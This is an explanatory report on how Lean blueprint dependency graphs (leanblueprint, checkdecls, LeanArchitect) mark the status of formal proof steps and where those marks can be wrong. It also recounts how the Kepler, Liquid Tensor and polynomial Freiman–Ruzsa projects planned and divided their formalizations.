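# How blueprint dependency graphs track the verified steps of a formal proof

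## What is a blueprint of a formal proof?

A blueprint is a written plan of a large mathematical proof that people want a computer to check in full. It reads much like an ordinary mathematics paper, with numbered definitions, lemmas and theorems, but it links each item to the computer code that states or proves it. It also includes a graph with a node for each item, arrows that show which items depend on others, and colours that show the state of the work. Blueprints are common among projects in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check.

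### What Lean checks

*A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) defines a formal proof as one in which a computer has checked every logical inference, however obvious to a mathematician, back to the axioms of mathematics. The paper describes two stages in formalizing a proof. The first is to expand the published proof by filling in the steps and background that its author left to the reader, and the second is to transcribe the expanded text into the language of a proof assistant.

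Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean's logic, a mathematical statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the claimed type. The kernel, a small part of Lean, does this for every finished proof. Most people write short commands that build these objects rather than writing them by hand. An automatic search or an AI system can also build them, and the kernel checks them in the same way.

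Other proof assistants have the same design. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that in HOL Light, an older system with a kernel of only a few hundred lines, this design reduces the risk of a false theorem to the risk of an error in the kernel. The same reasoning applies to Lean, although the line count is specific to HOL Light.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, a property this report calls statement fidelity. The Kepler conjecture, for example, says that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74 percent. The formal version that Hales and his collaborators proved does not mention density. It states that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² ball centres. A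 person has to make the easy argument that connects the two. N balls have a total volume of 4πN/3 and the sphere has a volume of 4πr³/3, so the balls fill about N/r³ of the sphere (balls that stick out at the edge change this share by an amount that vanishes as r grows). The formal statement bounds N/r³ by π/√18 + c/r, and c/r goes to zero as r grows.

Lean projects build on Mathlib, the Lean community's human-reviewed library of mathematics, instead of starting from the bare axioms. *Formalising the h-principle and sphere eversion* (Massot, van Doorn and Nash, 2022) reports that Mathlib had more than 250 contributors and almost a million lines of code in September 2022. *Is Math Curvy?* (Dasgupta, 2026) gives a more recent count of 619,518 declarations and 12.5 million logical dependencies among them, though this count deserves some caution because the paper is self-published.

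### How unfinished work compiles

A long project needs some way to leave a gap and carry on. In Lean the word `sorry` does this. It takes the place of a missing proof and lets the file compile:

```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := sorry
theorem add_swap_five (a : Nat) : a + 5 = 5 + a := add_swap a 5
```

The first line states that two natural numbers have the same sum in either order, but gives no proof. The second states a special case and proves it by applying the first line to a and 5. Lean compiles both and prints a warning only for the first. The second gets no warning because it contains no `sorry` of its own, but its proof still depends on the unproved first line.

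The word `sorry` uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's reference manual. Lean developer Kyle Miller explained in a Lean Zulip chat (2024) that `sorry` is therefore not, strictly speaking, an unfinished proof, though people treat it as one by convention. The kernel has checked both lines above and found them correct, given this axiom. Lean tracks the axioms each theorem depends on, and the Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* recommends the command `#print axioms` for listing them. The output for `add_swap_five` would include `sorryAx`, while the output for a finished theorem of ordinary mathematics should include at most three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice.

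A team can state the main theorem and the lemmas it seems to need, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, and then prove the theorem from the lemmas before proving any of the lemmas.

### Why a long proof has to be cut up

Formalizing a proof can be a very large project. The proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 300 pages of text, in addition to its computer calculations, and Hales, Harrison and colleagues estimated in 2009 that formalizing it might take about twenty work-years. Formal proofs also tend to be longer than their sources, and the ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor.

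Part of the extra length comes from facts that mathematicians don't bother to prove in papers. Massot and his co-authors formalized a theorem which implies that a sphere can turn inside out, passing through itself but never forming a crease. They needed to know that the complement of a line in three-dimensional space is "ample", a technical condition on how a set spreads around a point. They call this intuitively obvious but found no informal source that explains it, so they had to write the lemma themselves. They also found that a single lemma with many conclusions, which is convenient on paper, worked less well in Lean than a separate lemma for each property.

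In the Kepler project, dividing the labour was itself a reason to write a plan. Hales and colleagues made its chapters as independent of one another as they could and broke long proofs into series of shorter lemmas, "to permit a large collaboration". This works because a person who uses a lemma needs only its statement. The mathematician Terence Tao, who organized one of the best-known Lean projects, remarked that this "decoupling" lets contributors prove one lemma without fully understanding the whole proof, and lets mathematicians who do understand the whole work on the plan without knowing the mechanics of Lean. In an extract on John D. Cook's blog, Tao also notes that people can formalize a theorem before, after or alongside the lemmas it relies on.

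However, if a lemma turns out to be false, or true but too weak for its purpose, the work that depends on it has to change. Before the sphere eversion formalization began, there was already a full proof by the usual pen-and-paper standards, but the Lean community's *The sphere eversion project* reports that one chapter needed a great deal of work during the project to make its technical lemmas "both fully correct and actually sufficient". People therefore need to be able to keep editing the plan for such a project, and everyone involved needs to be able to see its current state.

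### What a reader of a blueprint sees

Most Lean blueprints are made with leanblueprint, a program by the mathematician Patrick Massot. Authors write the plan in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language of mathematics, and the program turns it into web pages. The documentation, PyPI's *Lean blueprints*, uses the sphere theorem, which Stephen Smale proved in 1958, as its example. Under a heading with Smale's name, a sentence in ordinary mathematical English says that there is a homotopy of immersions (a continuous deformation without creases) that carries the sphere to its mirror image through the centre. The statement links to the Lean declaration `sphere_eversion` and is followed by a proof in prose. In this example, the proof is a single joke sentence saying that everything follows from what came before, and the documentation asks users to write more than that in their own blueprints.

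The source text of this entry also lists what it relies on. The statement needs the definition of an immersion to make sense. The proof needs one general theorem and a lemma showing that the theorem applies to immersions. The program draws the graph from lists like these. According to the popular mathematics magazine Plus, rectangles stand for definitions, ellipses stand for lemmas and theorems, and an arrow runs from an item to each item that needs it. Smale's theorem would be an ellipse with three arrows coming in. An item's prerequisites are the items it relies on, directly or through others, and its dependents are the items that rely on it.

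Since January 2024, the program has by default left out every arrow that a longer path already implies (Massot, 2024, *blueprint changes*). For example, if B uses A, and C uses both A and B, the graph shows no arrow from A to C. The graph appears only in the web version, so readers of the PDF get the text without the graph showing progress.

Contributors can find where to help from the graph's colours, which show whether somebody has stated an item in Lean, whether somebody has proved it, and whether an item without code is ready to work on. More of the graph turns green as the work progresses.

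### From the Kepler conjecture to leanblueprint

The term "blueprint" is older than Massot's blueprint software. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998, but the full proof appeared only in 2006, after referees had failed to certify all of it. By then Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. By 2009 he and his collaborators were writing of a "blueprint edition", a second-generation proof with far more explicit detail, intended as the plan for the formal one. They had moved about 200 lemmas of elementary geometry from the original argument into a separate collection, because these relied most on the reader's intuition. The plan became a book in 2012, *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs*, and the team declared the project complete on 10 August 2014, in Flyspeck's *AnnouncingCompletion*. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone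 and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Massot's software, but Hales used it earlier, and Massot and his co-authors themselves refer to Hales's book and call the method a well-known strategy.

Flyspeck already had much of what a Lean blueprint has. The team revised the text and the formal proof together, correcting hundreds of small errors, and used permanent identifiers to keep the two linked when lemma numbers changed. The formal proof follows the blueprint, which differs from the 1998 proof in its geometry and in many details, so Hales and his co-authors do not claim that the original proof is free of error.

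The Kepler conjecture team handled the open parts of its proof differently from a Lean team using `sorry`. The full proof was too big for one session of HOL Light, so the team used a single session to prove a conditional theorem, which says that the Kepler conjecture is true if a long list of inequalities holds and a certain classification of graphs is complete. They established the two assumptions separately, and the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. Readers can see these assumptions in the statement of the conditional theorem. In Lean, a theorem's statement doesn't show whether its proof depends on a `sorry`, so `add_swap_five` looks the same before and after someone proves `add_swap`. Readers have to find that information elsewhere, and in a Lean project many will get it from the colours of the dependency graph.

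Massot wrote leanblueprint in 2020 for the sphere eversion project, a collaboration with Floris van Doorn and Oliver Nash. He had written the detailed plan before any formalization started, partly so that people from outside the field could contribute. The program added the graph and web pages with links into the Lean files. At least half a dozen projects were using it by the autumn of 2022, and the three collaborators finished the proof of their main theorem on 12 November 2022, according to *The sphere eversion project*, an entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index. Three large projects made blueprints familiar well beyond these early users: the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and the project on Fermat's Last Theorem, whose blueprint was still private in January 2024.

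All of these began with people writing the Lean code. The Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (September 2026) remarks that nobody needs to write Lean any more because AI can generate it. A commenter objected that people who do not know Lean do not know what they have formalized. Blueprints make it easy to hand work over to AI because they divide a project into small, well-defined tasks, which Zhu and colleagues consider suitable for automation. An AI system, like a volunteer, can work on a lemma without understanding the whole proof, and the lemma's node turns green whichever of them completes it.

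A reader who sees that green node might conclude that the proof of this lemma compiled, that no gap remains anywhere beneath it, or that the Lean statement means the same as the English sentence beside it. Each of these conclusions requires different evidence. In leanblueprint, the colours and arrows depend on declarations that authors type into the LaTeX file by hand. What can a reader justifiably conclude from a mark on a node, and is that enough to accept a step that an AI system wrote and to let other people build on it?

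## How does the graph decide what colour a node gets?

Leanblueprint reads a few commands that authors type around each item in the LaTeX text and applies a fixed rule for each status. It doesn't read the Lean code when it assigns colours, so the colours are only as accurate as the commands.

### The commands that authors type

Authors put each item in a LaTeX environment, a block of text with a type such as `definition` or `lemma`, and its proof in a separate `proof` environment. By default, leanblueprint makes a node for every definition, lemma, proposition, theorem and corollary. It matches each proof with the statement just before it, so an author who puts the proof somewhere else has to add the command `\proves` with the statement's label.

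Here is the source of one lemma in a made-up blueprint:

```latex
\begin{lemma}
  \label{lem:square}
  \lean{even_of_even_sq}
  \leanok
  \uses{def:parity}
  If $n^2$ is even, then $n$ is even.
\end{lemma}

\begin{proof}
  \leanok
  \uses{lem:product}
  If $n$ were odd, then $n^2 = n \cdot n$ would be odd
  by Lemma~\ref{lem:product}.
\end{proof}
```

The command `\label` names the lemma inside the blueprint, `\lean` gives the name of the matching Lean declaration, and `\uses` lists the labels of other nodes. The statement mentions even numbers, so it needs the definition of even and odd. The proof also needs a lemma about products of odd numbers.

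The command `\leanok` appears twice. Inside the lemma it means the statement exists in Lean, and inside the proof it means the Lean proof is complete. A definition has no proof, so it needs only one `\leanok`.

*Writing the blueprint* (Degenne, 2025), a guide for people helping Degenne formalize Brownian motion, describes when to add these marks. A new lemma has only a label, its text and its `\uses` lists. Once somebody has stated it in Lean, usually with `sorry` for the proof, they add `\lean` and the first `\leanok`. Degenne asks contributors to add the second `\leanok` when they submit the finished Lean proof.

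Two other commands affect the colours. Authors use `\notready` for an item that needs more work on paper before anyone tries to write it in Lean. They use `\mathlibok` instead of the first `\leanok` when the item is already in Mathlib. The proof of a Mathlib lemma still needs its own `\leanok`, even if the `proof` environment is otherwise empty. Degenne warns that without this `\leanok` the graph shows the lemma as unproved.

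### The rule for each status

The border of a node shows the state of its statement and the background shows the state of its proof. With leanblueprint's default colours, the rules are:

| Status | Colour | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not ready | Orange border | The statement has `\notready`. |
| Ready to state | Blue border | The statement has no `\leanok`, but every node in its `\uses` list is stated. |
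| Stated | Green border | The statement has `\leanok`. |
| In Mathlib | Dark green border | The statement has `\mathlibok`. |
| Ready to prove | Blue background | The proof has no `\leanok`, but every node that the statement or proof lists is stated. |
| Proved | Green background | The proof has `\leanok`. |
| Fully proved | Dark green background | The node is proved, and so is every lemma and theorem among its prerequisites. |

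A definition that exists in Lean gets its own light green background. A node's border stays black if the node is not stated, not ready to state and not marked `\notready`.

A blue background means that a node is ready to prove because all its prerequisites have been stated, even if some have not been proved. The legend on a typical graph describes these prerequisites as done, which a reader could mistake for proved. Requiring only statements is the right rule for handing out work, since a proof can use a lemma that is still `sorry`.

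The two "ready" statuses depend only on the nodes that an item lists directly. For "fully proved", leanblueprint also has to check everything those nodes depend on, directly or indirectly. Massot added the darker colour for this status in January 2024, together with `\notready`. Before that, a finished proof looked the same whether or not it relied on an unproved lemma.

Readers should also check each project's legend, because authors can change any of the colours with the command `\graphcolor`. The defaults listed in the documentation on PyPI include five greens, and the background of a proved lemma (`#9CEC8B`) is hard to tell from that of a definition (`#B0ECA3`).

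### A worked example

The lemma above could belong to a blueprint for the theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction has square 2. Suppose a² = 2b² for some fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then a² is even, so a is even, and we can write a = 2c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is even as well, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms.

Suppose the project has got this far:

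| Node | What it states | Nodes it lists | Marks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (definition) | n is even if n = 2k for some integer k, and odd if n = 2k + 1. | None | `\leanok` | Stated |
| Product (lemma) | The product of two odd numbers is odd. | Parity | `\leanok` on the statement | Stated, ready to prove |
| Square (lemma) | If n² is even, then n is even. | Parity, Product | `\leanok` on the statement and the proof | Proved, but not fully proved |
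| Lowest terms (lemma) | Every fraction can be written in lowest terms. | None | `\mathlibok` on the statement, `\leanok` on the proof | In Mathlib, fully proved |
| Root two (theorem) | No fraction has square 2. | Parity, Square, Lowest terms | `\leanok` on the statement | Stated, ready to prove |
| Root eight (corollary) | No fraction has square 8. | Root two | None | Ready to state, ready to prove |

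Product is an open node. Its Lean statement has `sorry` in place of a proof, and its only listed dependency is a definition already in Lean, so anybody can start on the proof.

Square has a finished proof, but it uses Product, which is unproved, so Square is in the same position as `add_swap_five` in the previous section. Leanblueprint gives Square the ordinary green background because of the second `\leanok`, but not the dark green, because one of its prerequisites is unproved. Running `#print axioms` on the Lean version of Square would list `sorryAx` for the same reason.

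Root two is ready to prove although nobody has proved Product. The rule requires only that the nodes Root two lists are stated, and all three are. Root two would still be ready to prove if Square were open too.

Root eight follows from Root two, because if x² = 8 then x/2 has square 2. Nobody has written its statement in Lean, but the statement lists no other nodes, so its border is blue. Its background is also blue, because its proof lists only Root two, which is stated. A volunteer could therefore write the statement and the proof together. If the author added `\notready` to this corollary, its border would turn orange.

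The graph would show only five arrows. Four form a chain from Parity through Product, Square and Root two to Root eight, and the fifth runs from Lowest terms to Root two. Parity is also on the dependency lists of Square and Root two, but the graph omits those arrows as redundant.

Suppose a volunteer proves Root two next and adds the second `\leanok`. Root two's background turns green, but not dark green, because Product, two steps below it, is still unproved. When somebody proves Product and marks it, Product, Square and Root two all turn dark green at once, even though only one mark in the text has changed.

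### Does a missing definition block "fully proved"?

If instead every lemma and theorem had its marks but nobody had written the definition of parity in Lean, it seems that Root two would still show as fully proved. The documentation gives no explicit rule for this case.

In *Blueprint colors*, Jauslin (2024) reported a test in which the blueprint contained only one definition, with no Lean code. Leanblueprint gave the definition the border of something still to do and the background of something done. He understood the reasoning to be that definitions "always have correct proofs", because they need none. If leanblueprint applies the same reasoning to prerequisites, a definition missing from the Lean code can't stop the nodes that depend on it from turning dark green.

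Yaël Dillies, who maintained several blueprints, said in the discussion that this combination should never happen, and Massot replied that his changes to the colours in January might have broken something. Alex Kontorovich, who leads the Prime Number Theorem And project with Tao, was more concerned that the border was hard to see "without squinting", which made unformalized definitions look formalized.

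This matters less if the marks are accurate. Lean won't compile a statement that mentions a missing definition, so Square couldn't accurately be marked as stated before Parity was in Lean, unless Square's Lean statement avoided the blueprint's definition, for example by spelling out n = 2k or using Mathlib's version. The lemma's mark would then be accurate, but the graph would show a definition that the Lean proof doesn't use.

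### What `checkdecls` checks

According to the documentation on PyPI, `\leanok` "claims" that an item is fully formalized, but leanblueprint does not test this claim.

*Coordinating large formalization projects* (Massot, 2025) lists four components of the blueprint software. One reads LaTeX, one handles `\uses` and draws the graph, and one adds `\lean`, `\leanok` and the links to Lean declarations. These three are written in Python and JavaScript. Only the fourth, a small program called `checkdecls`, contains Lean code, and its purpose is to avoid dead links.

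`checkdecls` checks that every name in a `\lean` command matches a declaration in the compiled project or in a library it uses, such as Mathlib. Degenne gives the example of an author who types `maximal_ineqd` instead of `maximal_ineq`. The program reports that the declaration is missing, and the author corrects the spelling or adds an import.

`checkdecls` doesn't check whether a declaration contains `sorry`. Suppose an author put `add_swap`, the unproved theorem from the previous section, in a blueprint and typed `\leanok` on both the statement and the proof. `checkdecls` would find a declaration with that name and report no problem, and the node would turn dark green. It also doesn't check whether the declaration matches the blueprint's statement, so it would report no problem if the author linked `add_swap` to Smale's theorem about turning a sphere inside out.

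A mark can also become false later. Suppose a contributor changes a definition, finds that an old proof no longer compiles, and puts `sorry` back in. The `\leanok` stays in the LaTeX file until somebody deletes it. A finished proof can also go unmarked, which makes the project look less complete than it is. At worst, an unmarked proof leads somebody to duplicate work, whereas a false `\leanok` can lead people to rely on a result that nobody has proved.

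Massot kept the text separate from the code because he wanted the source to be ordinary LaTeX, so that authors could copy from existing papers and anyone could contribute with any editor. When Kontorovich suggested in January 2024 putting the text inside the Lean files, Massot answered that the consensus was to keep it separate, so that people who know no Lean can write and maintain a blueprint. However, people who can't read the Lean code can't easily tell whether a `\leanok` is true, so they have to rely on whoever typed it.

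### Typed arrows

The arrows also come from lists that the author types in, and "fully proved" depends on them. If the list for the proof of Square in our example had left out Product, Square would have only a definition below it and would turn dark green immediately, even though Product would still be unproved and `#print axioms` would still list `sorryAx`. A missing entry can also make an item look ready to state before the definitions it needs are in Lean.

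People have asked whether leanblueprint could take the arrows from `\ref`, LaTeX's existing command for cross-references. Massot thinks this would lose a great deal of flexibility and precision, and that typing `\uses` takes negligible effort in practice. Precision would suffer because authors often refer to a lemma just to compare it with another one. He suggests that leanblueprint could instead warn authors about a `\ref` with no matching `\uses`, which would catch some forgotten arrows.

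Sometimes authors deliberately leave out arrows. Degenne's project had many small lemmas that follow immediately from a definition. Nobody listed them where they were used, so they formed a cloud of nodes that seemed to have no purpose. In November 2025 he proposed adding an artificial lemma for each such definition that lists all of its small lemmas, so that authors could list this one node instead. This makes the graph easier to read, but as Degenne acknowledges, it no longer shows which of the small lemmas a proof uses. It also makes "fully proved" stricter than necessary, because a theorem that lists the artificial lemma can't be marked fully proved until every lemma in the bundle is proved, including ones the theorem never uses.

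Most results from Mathlib don't appear in the graph. When a contributor asked whether every Mathlib result used in a proof needs a node, Degenne replied that he had been adding only definitions. This is reasonable for a plan, since nobody needs to prove those results again, but it makes the blueprint's graph much smaller than the one inside Lean. In *Actual graph*, Massot (2021) extracted the Lean graph from the code of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, including everything the project needed from Mathlib and Lean's core library. He described the blueprint's graph, by contrast, as what people think the dependencies are.

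### How LeanArchitect reads the status from the code

LeanArchitect, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2026, takes both the marks and the arrows from the Lean code. It writes the `\leanok`, `\mathlibok` and `\uses` commands that a person would otherwise type, and leanblueprint then draws the graph by the same rules as before.

Authors attach a tag to each Lean declaration that should be a node. In our example, the theorem about the square root of 2 might look like this:

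```lean
@[blueprint "thm:root-two"
  (statement := /-- No fraction has square $2$. -/)]
theorem root_two (x : ℚ) : x ^ 2 ≠ 2 := by
  sorry_using [even_of_even_sq, lowest_terms]
```

The tag holds the label and the English sentence. LeanArchitect works out the rest from the other declarations this one mentions. If it finds a tagged declaration, it records an arrow and stops following that path. If it finds an untagged one, it looks inside that one too, and continues until it reaches a tagged declaration or an axiom. It does this separately for the statement and the proof, so each has its own list.

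The proof gets its `\leanok` if this search doesn't reach `sorryAx`. If the proof of Square relied on a helper lemma with no node of its own, a `sorry` in the helper would prevent Square from getting the mark, because the search looks inside untagged declarations. The search stops at Product because it is tagged, so if Product contained a `sorry`, Square would still appear as proved but not fully proved, just as it did with accurate typed marks. `#print axioms` would give a different result because it continues through tagged declarations.

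LeanArchitect adds `\mathlibok` when the module that defines the declaration belongs to Mathlib or to one of a few more basic libraries.

A proof that consists only of `sorry` mentions no lemmas, so LeanArchitect can't infer any arrows from it, and the graph would lose the plan for the theorems that still need work. The code above therefore uses `sorry_using`, which leaves the same gap but also records which lemmas the author expects the proof to need. The arrows reflect that expectation until somebody finishes the proof and removes the placeholder. After that, they come from the lemmas the proof actually uses.

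Zhu and colleagues illustrate both cases with a proof by induction that a + b = b + a, using their own definition of the natural numbers. The base case is complete and relies on the lemma that 0 + a = a. The author never typed the lemma's name, because Lean's automatic simplifier found it. LeanArchitect still draws the arrow, since it inspects the proof that Lean built rather than the text the author wrote. The inductive step is unfinished and has a `sorry_using` that names a second lemma. The graph therefore has one arrow from finished work and one from the author's plan, and they look the same.

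Authors can also replace the arrows the program infers with their own, according to the package's page on Reservoir, and Zhu and colleagues describe options for adding or excluding particular arrows. An author might do this to keep a graph readable, for example. But excluding the arrow to an open lemma could make a node turn dark green too early, just as a forgotten `\uses` can.

### What the conversions found

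Zhu and colleagues wrote a script that converts existing blueprints to LeanArchitect, and tested it on five projects: Carleson, Brownian Motion, Infinity Cosmos, Fermat's Last Theorem, and Prime Number Theorem And. They compared the converted blueprints with the hand-typed originals and found several kinds of mistake in the originals.

In the Carleson project, one theorem was unused because the Lean proofs relied on a closely related theorem instead. In Brownian Motion, an arrow was missing, so the graph showed a lemma as unused even though the Lean code used it. Some theorems in Mathlib weren't marked `\mathlibok`. Infinity Cosmos had put `\leanok` and `\uses` only on the statements of theorems and not on their proofs. Under leanblueprint's rules, a theorem counts as proved only if its proof has `\leanok`, so that graph couldn't show how much the project had finished.

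Zhu and colleagues give these as examples and don't report how many errors they found in each project, so we can't calculate an error rate. None of the examples is the most worrying kind of error, a `\leanok` on a proof that still contains `sorry`. Because the list isn't complete, this is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. Most of the examples make a project look less finished or less connected than it is. The missing arrow is more serious, since the same kind of omission could hide an open lemma from the "fully proved" rule.

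Prime Number Theorem And was the first outside project to adopt LeanArchitect for its main blueprint. It aims to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are, along with related results. Contributors already kept the blueprint text inside their Lean files, using an earlier tool by Jauslin and Kontorovich, but still had to type `\leanok` and `\uses` by hand. The switch in January 2026 took Zhu and colleagues about a day. The main drawback was that people with contributions already under review had to rewrite them in the new format.

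After the switch, the project no longer had to maintain the marks by hand. Tao called the automatic colours and marks "very pleasant" for a maintainer. The inferred arrows also helped him notice that a lemma had the wrong statement, because its AI-written proof used none of the lemmas around it. This account covers one project and comes from the people who built the tool, although Tao wasn't one of them and made his comment in public. The case for computing the marks doesn't depend much on this testimony, because people sometimes forget to update a mark, and a program that searches the code for `sorryAx` avoids that error.

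### What LeanArchitect leaves to people

LeanArchitect can only infer the status of a node that has Lean code. Until somebody writes a declaration for an item, its text and arrows stay in the LaTeX file, where people maintain them by hand. In the workflow that Zhu and colleagues recommend, mathematicians first write the whole plan in LaTeX with hand-written `\uses` commands, and the project replaces the entries one at a time as Lean code appears. A graph in the middle of a project can therefore contain both hand-written and computed marks. Leanblueprint gives them the same colours, so a reader must check the source to tell which kind a node has.

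The test for a finished proof also checks only for `sorryAx`, so a proof that relies on some other unproved axiom added to the project by a contributor would still get its `\leanok`. The program doesn't check whether the Lean statement matches the English sentence, but it puts them side by side, which makes them easier for a person to compare.

Some limits are practical. Lean editors don't highlight LaTeX or give feedback on it, so writing long passages inside a Lean file is awkward. Massot had raised the same objection to single-file blueprints, adding that they are harder for contributors who don't use Lean. A Lean declaration can belong to only one node, which causes trouble if the blueprint states the same lemma twice. The extra steps also add points where the automatic build can fail. Zhu and colleagues regard these as gaps in the tools rather than faults in the design, which seems fair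 at least for editor support.

Verso Blueprint is a newer package from leanprover, the GitHub organization that hosts Lean. It also computes progress from the Lean code and counts each `sorry` automatically. Authors write the text in Verso, a documentation system made for Lean, and give each node a label that connects the text to the Lean code, the graph and a summary page. They still write `uses` references in the text, so they can presumably forget one.

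## How did three large Lean projects use their graphs?

Leanblueprint colours every graph by the same rules, but the three projects that made blueprints familiar used their graphs for different purposes. The Liquid Tensor Experiment had two graphs that showed how the parts of its proof depended on each other, though its contributors mostly found work by talking to each other. In the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, Terence Tao used the graph to make lists of small tasks for volunteers. Kevin Buzzard planned to hand out work on Fermat's Last Theorem in a similar way, and he still wants to produce a document that lets people explore the proof.

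### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem is part of condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces with objects that behave better in algebra. They had proved that Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1, where M is a space of measures and V is a complete vector space whose norm scales in an unusual way. Roughly, the Ext groups measure the ways to combine M and V into larger objects other than by placing them side by side.

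In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze wrote that the hope of using condensed mathematics for analysis over the real numbers depends on this theorem, so being 99.9 percent sure of it was not enough. As far as he knew, every study group on condensed mathematics had stopped before reaching this proof. He expected others to use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He had also once had a proof of a different conjecture that satisfied some top mathematicians before a fatal mistake turned up.

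Johan Commelin, who later led the project, had asked Scholze to publicly vouch for its importance. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he feared spending two years on the proof and then hearing from other mathematicians that they already knew the result.

By 20 January 2021, Commelin, Adam Topaz and Buzzard had written the statement of the main technical theorem in Lean. Commelin (2021) announced this in *liquid tensor experiment*, a discussion in the Lean chat, and asked for help. Riccardo Brasca replied that many people were ready to contribute but didn't know where to start, and that ideally there would be a list of things to do. Commelin expected a list to appear soon. In the meantime he suggested Lemma 9.7 of Scholze's lecture notes, which he also suggested later that day to another volunteer, Filippo Nuccio. Buzzard thought somebody should write out a detailed paper proof of what the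 project had to formalize.

The blueprint became that detailed proof. The Lean community's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* has two parts, each with its own graph. The first proves the technical theorem, and the second uses that theorem to prove the one in Scholze's challenge. The second part repeats some material so that people can read it on its own.

The team finished the Lean proof of the technical theorem first and announced it in June 2021, about six months after the challenge. The final theorem, the one Scholze had asked for, took another thirteen months. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) gives the completion date as 14 July 2022, during a workshop in Providence, Rhode Island. It names 18 people who worked on the formalization, including Brasca and Nuccio, and says that Scholze gave mathematical support throughout.

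#### Working above a gap

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, explain how people could work on parts of the proof before the parts beneath them existed. The project often needed the fact that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, which lets mathematicians use standard algebraic tools such as kernels and exact sequences. The first step is one line of Lean:

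```lean
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

Once this line is in place, everyone can use those tools. Anyone who also needs the rule for adding two maps between these groups can state it as a separate lemma with `sorry`. In the paper's example, somebody then splits the first gap into six, which makes seven with the extra lemma. If a contributor now defines the addition of maps in the right way, the extra lemma is true by definition, and two of the seven gaps close together. Commelin and Topaz call each `sorry` a unit of "mathematical debt" that the team has to fill in eventually but that doesn't hold anyone up in the meantime.

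This also works for definitions. The team couldn't state the final theorem without Ext groups, which take a lot of work to construct. They could write `sorry` for the construction and state its expected properties as lemmas. People who used Ext then had to rely on those properties, because there was no construction to look at. Later the team needed a more general version of Ext. When a construction is replaced, Lean reports an error wherever a proof depends on the old details, but proofs that use only the listed properties should still work.

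Mathematicians writing on paper sometimes cite the proof of a lemma instead of the lemma, because the proof shows something stronger than the statement. In Lean, once the kernel has accepted a proof, later work can use only the statement. Anyone who needs the stronger fact has to make it a separate lemma, which in a blueprint would usually mean a new node.

#### What Scholze and Commelin learned

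In a June 2021 post that Commelin and Topaz quote, Scholze wrote that one of his main problems in finding the proof had been that he was "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'". He thought readers had the same problem, and said Lean had helped in navigating the proof. Commelin and Topaz similarly conclude that a contributor needs to keep track of only the nearby part of the dependency graph and can choose work in their own field.

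They credit most of this to Lean, which tracks the dependencies whenever it checks the code. They wanted a tool that would show each contributor exactly which objects matter for the task at hand, and they describe Massot's blueprint software as a first approximation to it.

Scholze also came to understand his own argument better during the project. The proof handles a question about real numbers by moving it to a more arithmetic setting, and at first his justification for this was purely technical. In March 2021 he found an analogy with travel. The region you can reach by car in a given time is roughly a disc, but the region you can reach by combining buses, trains and planes has a much more irregular shape. He told the Lean chat that he now saw a conceptual reason for changing the setting. He found the analogy while writing a question for the website MathOverflow, so there is no particular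 reason to credit the graph.

The project also changed the proof. Scholze's written version relied on difficult earlier results about objects called Breen–Deligne resolutions, and Commelin found a way to avoid proving them.

### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project

In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao published a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. One version of it concerns a set A of binary strings of equal length, which are added digit by digit without carrying. A subspace is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members. Suppose the set of all sums of two members of A is at most K times as large as A. The conjecture says that A then fits inside shifted copies of a subspace no larger than A, and that the number of copies needed grows no faster than a fixed power of K. In the extreme case of {000, 011, 101, 110}, adding any two members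 gives a member of the set, so K is 1 and the set is itself a subspace.

The paper was a good candidate for formalization. According to Plus, it was 33 pages long and relied little on results from other papers. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, writes that Mathlib already had most of the definitions it needed. On 13 November, days after finishing his first Lean project, Tao invited volunteers to join this one.

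#### Cutting up the paper

Yaël Dillies set up a rough blueprint within about a day and divided the proof into 13 sections. Tao then filled in the lemmas. Hartnett writes that a lemma in an ordinary paper might take about 20 lines, but Tao aimed for about five so that many people could make small contributions.

In *Blueprint is starting!* (2023), Tao describes adding "stubs" to the Lean files, which at first held little more than the name and description of each lemma. He thought people could begin parts of the argument by stating lemmas about Ruzsa distance, a central notion in the proof, before the project had a working definition of it. Massot advised him to keep writing the blueprint and stating lemmas so that others could fill in the proofs, and to fix any faulty statements later.

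Tao and Dillies also had to decide how much detail to put in the graph. Tao had tried to match the Lean code almost one to one, with a node even for trivial corollaries. Dillies thought a blueprint was more useful with fewer items and suggested leaving out some of the easy results. Tao was happy to combine them, since one blueprint lemma can link to several Lean lemmas, but he wanted to add all the mathematics first.

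#### Claiming tasks

On 22 November Tao posted 22 tasks and asked people to claim them by replying. Most tasks had a short comment on how to approach the proof or what was delaying it. Buzzard commented in the thread, *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (2023), that the Liquid Tensor Experiment had used nothing like these lists, and that people there had mostly talked about what to do next.

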